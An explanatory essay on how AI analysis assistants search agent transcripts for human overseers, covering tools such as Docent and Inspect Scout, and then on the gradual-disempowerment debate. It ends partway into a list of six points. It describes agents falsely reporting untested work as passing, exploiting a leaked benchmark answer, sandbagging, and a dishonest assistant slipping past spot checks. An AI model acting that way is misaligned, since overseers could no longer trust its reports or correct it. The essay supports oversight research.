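# Using AI assistants to understand what large systems of AI agents are doing

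## How agent systems record their work and how an assistant searches the records

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent system consists of many agents working at once, often with some assigning work to others. These systems store records of what they do, and the records soon become too long to be read in full by an overseer, a person responsible for knowing what the system does and for correcting it. One response is to have another AI, called an analysis assistant, search the records to answer people's questions, explain what it finds and show the evidence on request. People disagree about whether those who work this way really understand the system they oversee. Much of the disagreement is about how the records are produced and how an assistant gets from billions of words to a one-page answer.

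### What a small agent system writes down

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its online shop's payment page. This lead agent assigns three other agents to help. One looks for the cause in the code, another writes the fix, and the third runs the tests. Some of the tests need a software package that isn't installed on the third agent's machine, so it skips them and reports that all tests pass. The lead agent accepts the report and tells the company that the bug is fixed.

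Each of the four agents leaves a transcript, which records the instructions it received, its actions, their results and, where the system keeps it, its written reasoning. This visible reasoning, which researchers also call the chain of thought, is the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. The third agent's reasoning might include its decision that the missing package does not matter. A log is any stored, time-ordered record of events in a system, so the transcripts and the shop server's list of incoming requests are both logs. A trace links the steps of one request as it passes between components or agents. Here, it would connect the company's request to the lead agent's instruction, then to the test command, and then to the mistaken report. Without a trace, someone would have to work out from wording and timestamps which instruction led to which command.

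A person can easily read four short transcripts, but a larger system could leave, for example, 1,300 transcripts of 2 million tokens each. A token is the unit in which models process text, roughly three-quarters of an English word. The transcripts would total 2.6 billion tokens, or about 2 billion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 130,000 hours, or 65 working years of 2,000 hours each.

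Even much smaller collections discourage readers. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) with 100 tasks, each run ten times, produces millions of tokens of output, according to Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Introducing Docent*. Docent is a tool from the research organisation Transluce that uses language models to summarise, search and group transcripts. An early use shows the appeal of asking questions about transcripts. OpenAI's model GPT-4o had solved 68.6% of runs on InterCode, a benchmark of 79 tasks in which an agent must recover a text hidden in a file system. Meng and colleagues asked Docent to group the reasons why the agent got stuck. Many concerned missing tools, so they asked which tools, then installed them and switched on network access. The solve rate rose to 78%, confirming that they had used two questions to find a fault in the test environment that they couldn't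 have seen from the score. The agent still never solved eleven tasks, and the researchers established by hand that four of these were broken.

### From raw records to a shortlist

An overseer of the 1,300-transcript system might ask how often agents reported passing tests they had never run. The assistant answers through a series of steps, and each step can lose information even if the assistant sincerely tries to help.

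*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and finds two ways of recording what agents do. Most systems build the recorder into the agent's own software, where it can store each model call and tool call along with the surrounding context. Others record from outside the agent. AgentSight, for example, monitors an agent's model traffic and its effects on the operating system. Answering the overseer's question requires both kinds of record, because the inside recorder stores the message about passing tests and the outside one shows whether the test program ever started. Few existing approaches combine the two. Existing approaches also record single calls more consistently than the connections between agents, so the logs may contain both sides of a handover without showing that they are linked.

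The next step is structuring, which puts records from different sources into a common form. In Docent, one "agent run" can hold several transcripts, so the shop's four transcripts would stay together. Wang and colleagues stress that a common form does not guarantee a common meaning. One framework may record "completed" when the tests have passed and another when the agent has merely stopped, and after conversion both entries look alike. Some structuring methods also add material. A system named Watson reconstructs an agent's probable reasoning from its inputs and outputs. This helps when no reasoning was recorded, but the added text is an inference that the agent did not write.

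Cleaning the data can lose evidence too. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and partners, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) work through an example with 1,247 transcripts of four models attempting hacking challenges. They dropped incomplete runs at the start. That is sensible for comparing scores, but it might remove evidence for the question about tests, because a run that crashed halfway is a likely place to find tests that never ran.

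In the same example, the models had scored lower than expected, and a few transcripts read by hand showed agents declining steps as too dangerous. Dubois and colleagues searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but a manual review found clear refusals in quite different words. The search's recall, the share of relevant items it finds, was too low to support a count of refusals. A search for "skipped" would likewise miss the shop's third agent if that agent had written that the remaining tests were out of scope.

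Database queries avoid the problem of wording by using recorded fields such as the model's name or the final score. They are fast, and the same query on the same data gives the same result. Docent's query language can list the tasks on which one model did worse than another, within one collection and up to 10,000 rows at a time. But a query can select only by what somebody stored as data, and later steps can find only what is in the selection. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) includes a demonstration that checked whether agents had cheated on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of software repairs. The coding agent Claude Code wrote a query that selected 200 runs marked as solved. These were the right runs for judging how much of a score is deserved, but the model that read them was not given failed attempts to cheat or successful cheats outside the 200.

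### Models that read, and rubrics that tell them what to look for

The transcripts that pass the filter go to a language model. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that a query returns a table and that Docent calls a model separately for each row, inserting the row's transcript into a prompt. By default, the prompt includes all the messages and leaves out metadata such as scores and settings, but a plan can include the metadata.

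A plan can reduce the amount of text the model reads by passing it only part of each transcript, such as the last five messages or the few on either side of the first error. The last five messages would be a bad choice for the overseer's question. The agent claims at the end that all tests pass, but it may have skipped tests hundreds of messages earlier, so the model would see the claim without the evidence against it. If the plan passes whole transcripts instead, the model may still miss that evidence, because language models tend to overlook items in the middle of long texts. Dubois and colleagues list how quickly reliability falls with length as one of the field's open questions.

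Some events are also spread across several transcripts. The third agent misreported the tests, but the company received a false assurance only because the lead agent passed the report on without checking it. Wang and colleagues found that many methods attribute a failure to one agent or one step, although the cause may be the exchange between agents. Docent can put all the transcripts of a run into one prompt, which helps here but makes the prompt longer.

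To answer "how often", the assistant needs a sweep, in which an AI model answers one fixed question about every transcript in the collection. The question is written as a rubric that defines each possible verdict. Dubois and colleagues used this method after their keyword search failed. Their rubric had four categories: earnest attempt at the task, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. They tried it on ten transcripts and then on twenty, and found that the grading model sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt. Then they compared the model's verdicts with a researcher's labels on 400 samples. The F1 score for whether a refusal had occurred was 0.998. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, and a perfect score is 1. The model chose the right category out of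 the four 99.0% of the time.

Those figures are excellent, but the validation also exposed a gap in the rubric. Some agents had declared the challenge unsolvable and given up, which the definition of indirect refusal did not mention, so the researchers widened it. Agreement with human labels measures how well a model applies a rubric, so it can be nearly perfect even when the rubric omits part of what people wanted to know. Refusal is also objective enough that one researcher could label it alone. By contrast, a speaker on Transluce's work said in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that even people struggle to agree on what counts as sycophancy, an AI's habit of telling users what they want to hear. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a tool with several ready-made sweeps, including one for refusals and one for signs that a model has detected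 that it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues say the best method for the second is still an open question.

Checking only the flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms but not misses, so Dubois and colleagues advise sampling the unflagged ones as well. But a sample can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose five of the 1,300 transcripts contain a false test report and the sweep flags three of them. An overseer who then reads 50 of the remaining 1,297 at random has about an 8% chance of finding at least one of the two the sweep missed.

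A sweep can also label everything an agent does, if someone supplies the labels. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a taxonomy of 10 actions, such as planning, retrieving and evaluating, divided into 46 subactions and 120 finer categories. It is based on 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in published papers. Two of the researchers independently labelled 20 unseen sentences. Their agreement was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for subactions on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and reaches 1 when two coders always agree. Agreement between a language model and the main human coder was 0.74 for actions and 0.71 for subactions. The test was small, but it suggests that a model can apply the broad labels, though somewhat less consistently than a second person would.

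Gao and colleagues used the labels to compare 100 transcripts from each of three systems. Two of these, SWE-Agent and HyperAgent, repair software. In SWE-Agent's transcripts, 29.5% of the labelled passages recorded the agent executing something and 15.7% recorded reasoning, compared with 17.3% and 24.0% in HyperAgent's. This profile indicates that the two systems work differently, though the difference may come partly from the tasks in each sample. It does not show whether any given action was sound. In the shop example, the third agent's false report would be counted as one more message sent. The labels also reflect what researchers had already chosen to write about. Gao and colleagues expect the finest categories to keep growing, and their software proposes a new label when no existing one fits.

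### Grouping the findings and summarising the summaries

A sweep of 1,300 transcripts yields 1,300 verdicts with explanations, which is still a lot to read. The usual next step is clustering, modeled on Clio, a system that the AI company Anthropic built to learn how people use its Claude models (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). In Clio, a model first extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic or language. The system converts one of these facets into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and an algorithm called k-means groups the embeddings around central points. A model then reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary. Finally, the system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad headings down to thousands of narrow ones, which an analyst can explore level by level.

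Clio's purpose was to find uses that nobody had thought to look for, and a run over 100,000 conversations cost only an estimated $48.81. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were known in advance, Clio put 94% into the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier than ones generated from a list of topics, so its accuracy on them is probably a little lower.

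Clustering works worst on rare events. Clio deliberately discards groups with too few users or conversations, because a small group might identify somebody. An overseer of agents may have no such privacy concern, but k-means still assigns every item to its nearest centre, so a lone strange transcript is hidden in a group whose title describes its more ordinary neighbours. The 2025 version of Docent instead had a large model propose categories for the results of a search and a smaller model assign each result to one of them. Transluce's advice for using the current Docent Agent still favours common failures, though. It suggests asking the agent to keep dividing groups until each failure is both frequent in the data and specific enough to fix. That suits a developer who wants a list of bugs, but an overseer worried about one disastrous run in 1,300 has to ask for something else.

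Anthropic also developed the other layered method, to detect misuse that no single record could reveal. When the company released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, a request to click a button might have been part of a website test or of a fraud that earns advertising money from thousands of automated clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the method. One model call summarizes each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. A further call combines hundreds of these summaries into a report on a user's overall pattern of activity, with citations to representative interactions. The instructions list known harms and tell the model to also flag anything else that looks plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list had not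 precisely covered.

If each transcript in the illustrative system is summarised in 300 tokens, the whole collection shrinks to 390,000 tokens, and the reading time falls from 65 years to about 20 hours. Each summary is then about 1/6,700 the length of its transcript. The summarising model selected which details to keep before anybody had asked about tests, so the summaries may omit details needed to answer that question.

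Anthropic's staff compared first-level summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether harm had occurred. The second-level summaries were harder to evaluate because they made broader inferences. Reviewers read the report on a user, and if they agreed that it pointed to a violation, they opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. They found the reports highly reliable. This procedure is good at catching false accusations, but it would miss a report that made a harmful user look harmless, because reviewers opened the interactions only when they agreed that a report pointed to a violation.

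### The report and the way back to the record

As of 2026, an overseer can use the Docent Agent to carry out these steps by typing a question in ordinary language into a coding assistant, and receives a report that cites the runs behind its claims. The assistant writes an analysis plan, a short program of database queries and model readings, and Docent displays each step with its prompt and results. Transluce introduced these plans because coding agents make mistakes in data analysis that aren't visible in the finished report, such as misreading file formats, making unfounded assumptions or picking convenient examples. A person can inspect the plan and approve the readings before they run, but approval is optional, and several of Transluce's own sample requests include an instruction to accept the plan automatically.

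Each step can cite only its direct inputs. One of Transluce's example programs selects 100 transcripts, has a model summarise the mistakes in each in a sentence or two, and asks a second model to sort the summaries into five to ten categories. The second model receives only the summaries, so it can't cite the transcripts. If a summary of the third agent's run mentions the missing package but omits the false report, the run will be sorted into a category about missing packages, and every citation will still be accurate. To discover the omission, a person has to follow the plan back through the earlier steps.

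The wording of a question can also cause errors. A model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if no valid one exists, so Transluce advises using comparisons to propose explanations and measurements to test them. Its investigation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex, summarised on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, ended with such a measurement. The model had scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It had run out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older model, and anyone can check this by counting. Models are also more likely to invent an answer when the records don't contain one.

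The main safeguard against all such errors is drill-down, which means moving from a summary to the passages of the record that support it. In Docent, clicking on a summary opens the transcript at the relevant place. This matters because summaries in the 2025 version often reported things that had not happened, as Meng and colleagues acknowledged. If a report lists 37 runs with false claims about tests, an overseer can open all 37 and strike out any listed by mistake. Drill-down can't recover runs that the filter excluded or the sweep failed to flag, because the report has no entries for them.

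If reading the passage doesn't settle why an agent acted as it did, the strongest check is to change something and run the agent again. A Docent search for unintended shortcuts found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved a hacking task on the benchmark Cybench by reading the answer in a setup file left exposed by accident. Meng and colleagues removed the answer from what the agent saw and resumed the run. The agent failed in ten further tries, which is good evidence that the leak explained its success. Another agent refused to plagiarise a story after an error message showed it a folder name containing "harmful_tools", but it complied when the folder was renamed.

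Wang and colleagues found that such interventions are still rare in the research, partly because they require an environment that someone can restore and replay. The shop could install the missing package and rerun its tests in minutes. But if the faulty payment page had meanwhile charged customers twice, a replay would not undo the charges, and the overseer would have only the records as evidence.

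## The case that people can keep up by asking

Keeping track of one company's agents is a small version of a larger problem. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without any AI trying to seize power. These systems serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to keep those people reasonably content. As AI takes over the work, that dependence fades, and people also become less able to steer these systems deliberately through voting and consumer choice.

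Suppose a town council lets AI agents draft its budget. Later it lets them negotiate with the contractors' agents, and then renew small contracts without a vote, because the councillors always approved the renewals anyway. Each step saves money. After ten years the councillors still vote on the budget, but they could not write a different one or say what would happen if they rejected it. The agents did what the council asked at every step, so this could happen even with intent alignment, which means that an AI sincerely tries to do what the person it serves wants.

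### Asking where an arrangement will lead

A critic in the online discussion of the paper argued that people will ask an AI what an arrangement is likely to lead to before they adopt it, and will choose another if the answer is that they will lose all control. For example, a councillor could ask what the council would still be deciding in ten years if agents renewed contracts without a vote. The assistant might point out that small contracts make up most of the town's spending, and suggest a lower limit or a yearly review.

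This reply relies on self-interest. Shareholders, board members and ministers want to keep their power, so they have a reason to ask for advice and to vote against a structure that would take that power away. They also don't need to slow their agents down. The critic expects AIs to run organisations and make most of the decisions, and claims only that people will at some point ask for advice about the arrangement itself. If a few organisations still escape human control, everyone else will have advisers to warn them and can respond through the courts. The critic admits that the argument isn't conclusive, and that problems which many parties have to solve together may be harder.

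The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar proposal in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025). The "intelligence curse" is the idea that states and companies will neglect people whose labour they no longer need. Greenblatt suggests giving every person an AI representative that is loyal to them and can compete with the AIs that others use. It would invest their money, pursue their interests as they direct, and warn them if, for example, shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a government. It would also tell them when they seemed to be making a mistake by their own standards, unless they had asked it not to.

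Greenblatt thinks such representatives would resolve most of the problem if people had them early, while they still had power. He is unsure whether good ones will arrive in time, but two of his other suggestions would help with that. Law or custom could require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, so that firms would compete to offer the most loyal representative. Companies could also release models more often. A person with an older assistant might be at a serious disadvantage against someone with a newer one, and more frequent releases would narrow the gap between the AI that advises an ordinary person and the AI its developer uses internally.

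Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) focuses on the people at the top. Davidson expects a few countries and companies to dominate AI, with dozens of people controlling them. If researchers solve alignment, those people can have truthful assistants, far more capable than any human, to tell them that their current course leads to catastrophe. Davidson finds it hard to see why leaders with such advice would keep competing until all of them had lost power. An agreement would need only a few parties, and their AIs could help them negotiate. The parties would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. He expects people to have time to act, because they could study a gradual loss of influence as it happened and use AI to work on it, whereas a coup may succeed before anyone can respond.

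Davidson also disputes that handing decisions to AI is a loss in itself. Kulveit and colleagues warn that politicians may come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, and even on what the law is. Davidson answers that this would be good if the AI were well aligned, because it would be more competent than the politicians. In business, he says, an owner could compete by letting AIs earn as much money as possible with no oversight, and would still decide how to spend the profits.

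An owner can stay in control of AIs without following what they do. This requires far less of people than understanding an agent system, but it depends entirely on the AIs being aligned, since an owner who never checks on them would not notice if they began to serve somebody else.

Both posts are informal. Davidson calls his "very rough", and Greenblatt spent about an hour and a half on his. They mainly doubt that all people will lose power, and both find it plausible that a small group will end up with most of it. Davidson guesses that if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of everyone is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This offers little to a town councillor, though the representatives Greenblatt describes would offer more if somebody supplied them.

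### Assistants built for oversight

Finding out what is in 1,300 transcripts is a different job from predicting where a form of government will lead, and Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, makes the optimistic case for it in *Oversight Assistants*. He starts from an old problem in AI safety. As the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* explains, people do not become able to reliably evaluate harder tasks as AI improves, so at some point they need AI to help them judge what other AI has done. Steinhardt argues that ordinary chatbots are not enough, because they will not be better than people at oversight until AI in general is better than people, which will be too late. He wants to train assistants specially for oversight, so that they can get ahead of the systems they examine.

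He thinks this is feasible because discoveries in oversight are often hard to make but easy to check. Finding a situation in which a coding assistant puts malware into a user's program may take an enormous search, but once someone has found one, others can confirm it by looking at the program. An automatic judge can do much of this checking, and its scores can be used to train the searching model. Transluce used this method to train models that searched through more than 40 million tokens and found, among other things, cases of AI systems getting angry at users and reinforcing their delusions.

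In another of Steinhardt's examples, researchers trained a small model to describe in words which inputs activate a given neuron, one of the small units that make up a neural network. They scored candidate descriptions by how well each predicted the neuron's real activity, then trained the model on the descriptions that scored best. It outperformed GPT-4, which Steinhardt thinks is probably about ten times its size. This is good evidence that a small specialized model can beat a stronger general-purpose one when there is something to measure the answers against. It is weaker evidence about questions of judgement, such as whether an agent had a good reason to skip a test. One open problem Steinhardt lists is how to evaluate assistants when human judgement is unreliable.

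The finished assistant would work through conversation. A user might have a vague worry that an agent is cheating, and the assistant would show examples and ask questions until they had agreed on a question precise enough to answer with evidence. Steinhardt would judge the assistant by testing whether the user could then correctly answer probing questions about the system. This test is demanding, and it is better than asking people whether they feel well informed.

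In *Oversight Foundation Models*, a talk given in September, Steinhardt (2026) would like to ask questions that a transcript cannot settle, such as whether a model has an objective it would not admit to if asked directly, and in which important situations it sandbags, or deliberately performs below its ability. To answer these, an assistant might have to examine the model's internal activity and training data as well as its behaviour. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes a single training objective for such assistants. Transluce hopes this objective will be as general for oversight as predicting the next token has been for AI abilities overall.

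### The comparison with human reports

Leaders already answer for organisations they can't observe directly. A minister depends on reports that have passed through several layers of officials, and an assistant only has to improve on those reports to be worth having. If each of five layers passes on 80% of what the minister would want to know, only about a third of it arrives. Officials may also leave out failures they would be blamed for. When the minister asks about a missing detail, the person who knew it may have forgotten it or changed jobs.

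An assistant works from stored records, so it can reread them whenever the question changes. It can explain the same incident to an engineer as a sequence of commands and to a councillor as a bill the town paid twice. People can ask it forty follow-up questions, including some they would be embarrassed to ask a senior colleague, without taking up a colleague's time. Systems that summarise summaries do bring back some layers between an overseer and the original records, but the overseer can still go directly to those records.

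An overseer can give the same records to AI assistants from three companies, keep their answers separate and look closely wherever they disagree. Human organisations would find this advantage the hardest to match, because a minister can't run the department twice to see whether other officials would tell the same story. Some researchers would go further and have AIs debate one another in front of a human judge. Steinhardt argues similarly that if one summary leaves out something important, a person who also sees a summary that includes it should prefer the second. All these comparisons depend on the assistants not making the same mistake.

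### Five premises, and what alignment does for each

The argument that people can understand large agent systems by asking about them needs five things to be true:

1. Records exist of the events that matter.
2. Assistants can read all of these records and find what bears on a question.
3. Assistants answer honestly.
4. People ask the questions that matter and heed the answers.
5. Checking a few answers is enough to tell people whether they can trust the rest.

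If all five hold, an overseer who has personally read almost nothing can still find out what the agents are doing in time to correct it.

Intent alignment helps most with honesty. An assistant that sincerely tries to help someone who wants the truth will not knowingly mislead them. But the assistant has to serve the person asking, not the company whose agents are being examined. The person also has to want the truth. Arguing against his own view, Davidson describes a scenario in which people prefer AIs that flatter them and justify what they are already doing. Developers stop offering AI that is truthful about subjects that make them look bad, and then deceive themselves about what they are selling. Eventually even a company's owners have no honest adviser.

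Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though he still thinks it unlikely. AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check it, and he thinks this truthfulness might well carry over to other subjects. Employees would have strong reasons to want honest answers, and a company could always keep a truthful model for its own use. He also expects AIs to improve alignment. If they are aligned well enough to make some progress on the problem, millions of them, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, could spend years making their successors more trustworthy. *Oversight Assistants* adds a more modest reason for confidence. Specialised assistants can be much smaller than the leading models, so they may be less likely to develop strange aims.

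Alignment does much less to support the first two premises, since even a sincere assistant can't recover what no system recorded and may miss some of what the records contain. It also can't read a contractor's logs if the contractor refuses to share them.

Sincere assistants would help somewhat with asking and heeding, because they can raise matters nobody thought to ask about, as Greenblatt wants his representatives to do. But they can't make a busy councillor read the warning, or make the council give up a saving because of it. Kulveit and his co-author David Krueger reply to the optimists that institutions and competition often keep leaders from acting on good advice.

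How much an overseer can learn from a few checks also depends on whether the assistant is aligned. If 5% of an assistant's answers contain honest errors scattered at random, an overseer who checks 60 answers has about a 95% chance of catching at least one error. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. But a dishonest assistant that lied in only one important answer out of a thousand would pass the same check about 94% of the time, even if it didn't know which answers the overseer would check. Honest errors can also go undetected if they cluster in a few difficult cases that the sample misses.

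Some answers are also much easier to check than others. An overseer who doubts a list of false test reports can open the runs on it. But if an adviser predicts that an arrangement will leave the council powerless in ten years, the council has nothing comparable to inspect. The adviser's record on shorter forecasts would be some guide, but by the time the council learns whether the long one was right, it may no longer be able to choose differently. Steinhardt's point that findings are easy to verify therefore supports asking what agents have done much more than it supports the forecasts that Greenblatt and Davidson want people to rely on.

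## The case that asking will not be enough

Suppose the assistant that advises the town council is honest, capable and loyal to the councillors, and it warns them that they will soon be unable to refuse the agents' budget. The sceptics' best arguments apply even in this case, because they concern what people can still do with a true answer and whether people will keep the time and skill to ask for one.

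### Whether anyone can afford to stop and ask

One sceptic in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition will rule out pausing for human deliberation. Once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to reach a thoughtful decision will lose to one that doesn't. Leaders who reject an arrangement because it would disempower people will probably struggle to keep their positions.

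In the sceptic's simple model, two teams, A and B, each consist of people and AIs, with the people in charge at the start. Each team decides whether its people should stay in charge for the next week, and only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A's people ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B's people ask for the same thing, provided they are sure to stay in charge. The sceptic predicts that team A will survive but its people will no longer be in charge, even though both AIs did what their people asked.

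The optimist who had argued that people will ask for advice questioned the rule that only one team survives, and doubted that B's condition puts it at much of a disadvantage. In the optimist's version, two AI companies compete, and B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If researchers have solved alignment, B's AI can gather power just as A's does and leave its people to decide how to use the resources in the long run. B then wins almost half the time. If alignment is unsolved, B might spend a month on safety work that has a 50% chance of succeeding. B then wins only if it began more than a month ahead (a 2/6 chance) and the work succeeds, so its chance of winning falls to 1/6, which is a heavy loss but one that B suffers only once.

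The sceptic expects groups that check whether their AIs are aligned to lose ground repeatedly. Even a perfectly aligned AI doesn't deserve trust until somebody has strong evidence that it is aligned. Gathering that evidence will be expensive, and rivals who skip it will move ahead. A group that gives up 10% of its power once keeps 90%, but one that starts level with a rival and falls 1% further behind every week has 59% of the rival's power after a year and 7% after five years.

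Understanding an agent system by asking about it takes repeated work, because the agents produce new transcripts every week. The optimist proposes asking only about the overall arrangement, which avoids most of this work but gives up on following what the agents do.

The force of the competition argument depends on when the overseer asks questions. Agents have to wait if a person approves each decision, but they can keep working while someone asks about finished work. The overseer's salary is a minor cost in a system of 1,300 agents. But if agents can sign a contract in seconds, an accurate answer an hour later comes too late to prevent it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects organisations to replace overseers who argue with the AI or slow it down, which would include those who insist on asking first.

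### Who gets to ask

Another sceptic in the discussion, who writes as a co-author of the paper, asks who is meant by the "we" who will seek advice. Chief executives and prime ministers have less freedom than they appear to. In exchange for status and some power, they serve the needs of the institution they nominally lead, often without noticing. Organisations also develop and deploy most AIs, so an assistant may be aligned to a ministry or a company rather than to the person using it.

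The sceptic imagines such an assistant telling the truth about a problem but not being allowed to help solve it. Someone asks it about the loss of human control. It agrees that the danger is real and that only a massive reform of government would avert it, but says it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government and offers mental health tips instead.

The optimist replies that people explicitly control organisations and will continue to, and that those in charge will at least insist that the AIs be honest with them. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, partly agrees, saying that at some point agents aligned to one person or organisation will start working on the problem for that person or organisation. The optimist also concedes that some people may seize power by denying others access to advisers or by manipulating the advice. The optimist's argument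 is therefore much stronger for a major shareholder than for an employee or a citizen.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud compares today's powerful people to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison suggests that being well placed and well informed may not be enough. However, no aristocrat had an adviser who could reliably predict how factories would affect the value of land, and the optimists are counting on reliable forecasts.

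Some people will have good advisers and ignore them. One participant in a related discussion treats this as a limited loss, because even if only 1% of people listened properly, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold but would not disappear. This is somewhat reassuring about humanity as a whole, but offers little reassurance about the 99% who didn't listen properly.

### How supervising wears down the supervisor

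Even an overseer with time and authority has to recognise a bad answer. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how automating an industrial process can make the operator's job harder. The operator is left to watch the process and take over when something goes wrong, which requires manual skill as well as the cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator brings the process smoothly to a new level with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching can become like an inexperienced one.

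Designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, according to Bainbridge, quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018). Yet designers still leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary set with little support for doing them. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that people also need time to switch from monitoring to controlling.

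An engineer who has repaired many payment pages knows that a missing package can cause tests to be skipped, and will ask about it. A successor who has only read reports may not. An analysis assistant can partly make up for this by explaining what a skipped test is and suggesting that the successor look for some. This is more help than Bainbridge's operators had, because their instruments offered no explanations. But the successor still has to decide whether the assistant's explanation makes sense.

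*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Its evidence includes an observational study across several medical centres that linked the use of AI in colonoscopy to a loss of skill among doctors, though other changes may have contributed. It also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it is hard to tell what this implies for overseers.

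A study of experienced developers who supervised coding agents is more relevant. The developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became less familiar with the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. In the shop example, the same habits would have let the third agent's false report through. The study shows that capable people take risky shortcuts, but it doesn't show that their abilities decline over the years. People who ask an assistant their own questions may also stay more alert than people who approve one request after another.

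Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. This answer is convincing for approval prompts but less so for analysis assistants, which also return results for people to evaluate.

They argue that better explanations and logs are necessary but will not solve the problem on their own. People need critical judgement to use an explanation, and heavy use of AI may erode that judgement. Explanations can also be wrong, or can lead readers to settle on an opinion too early. They also warn that tired overseers may approve plans quickly. If developers train models on those approvals, the models will learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. This would gradually make an honest assistant less honest,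 even if nobody intended it, so it is an alignment failure.

They group their remedies into six kinds:

| Kind of remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Overseers record their own view before they see the agent's, or say what evidence would change their minds |
| Decision design | Agents work freely within set limits and present related actions together for review |
| Behavioural monitoring | Employers track review times and rates of disagreement, and plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them |
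| Training and exercises | Overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Employers require breaks, rotate tasks and share long jobs between people |
| Role design | Employers choose overseers who have the right expertise and don't benefit from approving the work |

Several of these would suit people who work by asking. An overseer could write down a guess before asking for a count of false test reports, then open some transcripts if the answer was far from the guess. Planted errors are more informative. Airport security tests its screeners by inserting images of threats into X-ray scans of bags. A company could likewise add ten transcripts with known false reports to its 1,300 and see how many the overseer finds with the assistant's help. This would test the person and the assistant together, and it would work even if the overseer's judgement had already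 declined.

These remedies have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measures without paying more attention. Users may also dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. And if overseers spend one day a week working without AI to stay in practice, their employer loses a fifth of their oversight time, which a less careful rival would not accept.

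### Whether ten agents is the limit

Tom Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that a human can keep agents accurate and well behaved only when there are few of them, "perhaps fewer than ten", though he gives no data for that figure. With more agents, he says, no person or group could keep track of everything they do, and he wants to outlaw large swarms.

Ten agents may already be too many for someone who reads everything. At 2 million tokens each, ten transcripts would take about 1,000 hours to read, or half a working year. If the transcripts were as short as those in the shop example, one person could probably follow more than ten agents. A limit on the number of agents alone is a poor guide, because the length of the records and what the person needs to know also matter.

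Querying greatly raises the limit when the question is precise. In the AISI guide's hacking example, nobody had to follow 1,247 agents to learn how often they refused. But keeping track of everything the agents did would be a much larger task, and Davenport's estimate looks more reasonable for that task. The number of pairs of agents that could interact also grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 1,300 form 844,350. A company could hire 130 people to watch ten agents each, but the two agents in most pairs would then have different overseers.

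Davenport notes that researchers at Google DeepMind are counting on agents to monitor one another, though they admit that how to do this is an unsolved problem. He thinks people have to do the monitoring themselves. An analysis assistant falls between these options, because a person chooses the question and an AI does the reading. If that combination works, his argument for a ban is much weaker, at least where harm develops slowly enough for people to ask about it and respond.

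### The points in dispute

An intermediate view is that asking works under certain conditions. It has a good chance in a company that keeps full records, can halt its agents, employs engineers who still fix some bugs themselves, and won't lose its business by taking a day to investigate. It has a poor chance when a citizen questions a ministry's own assistant about a decision that has already taken effect. Many cases are less clear, and what people expect of them depends on six points:

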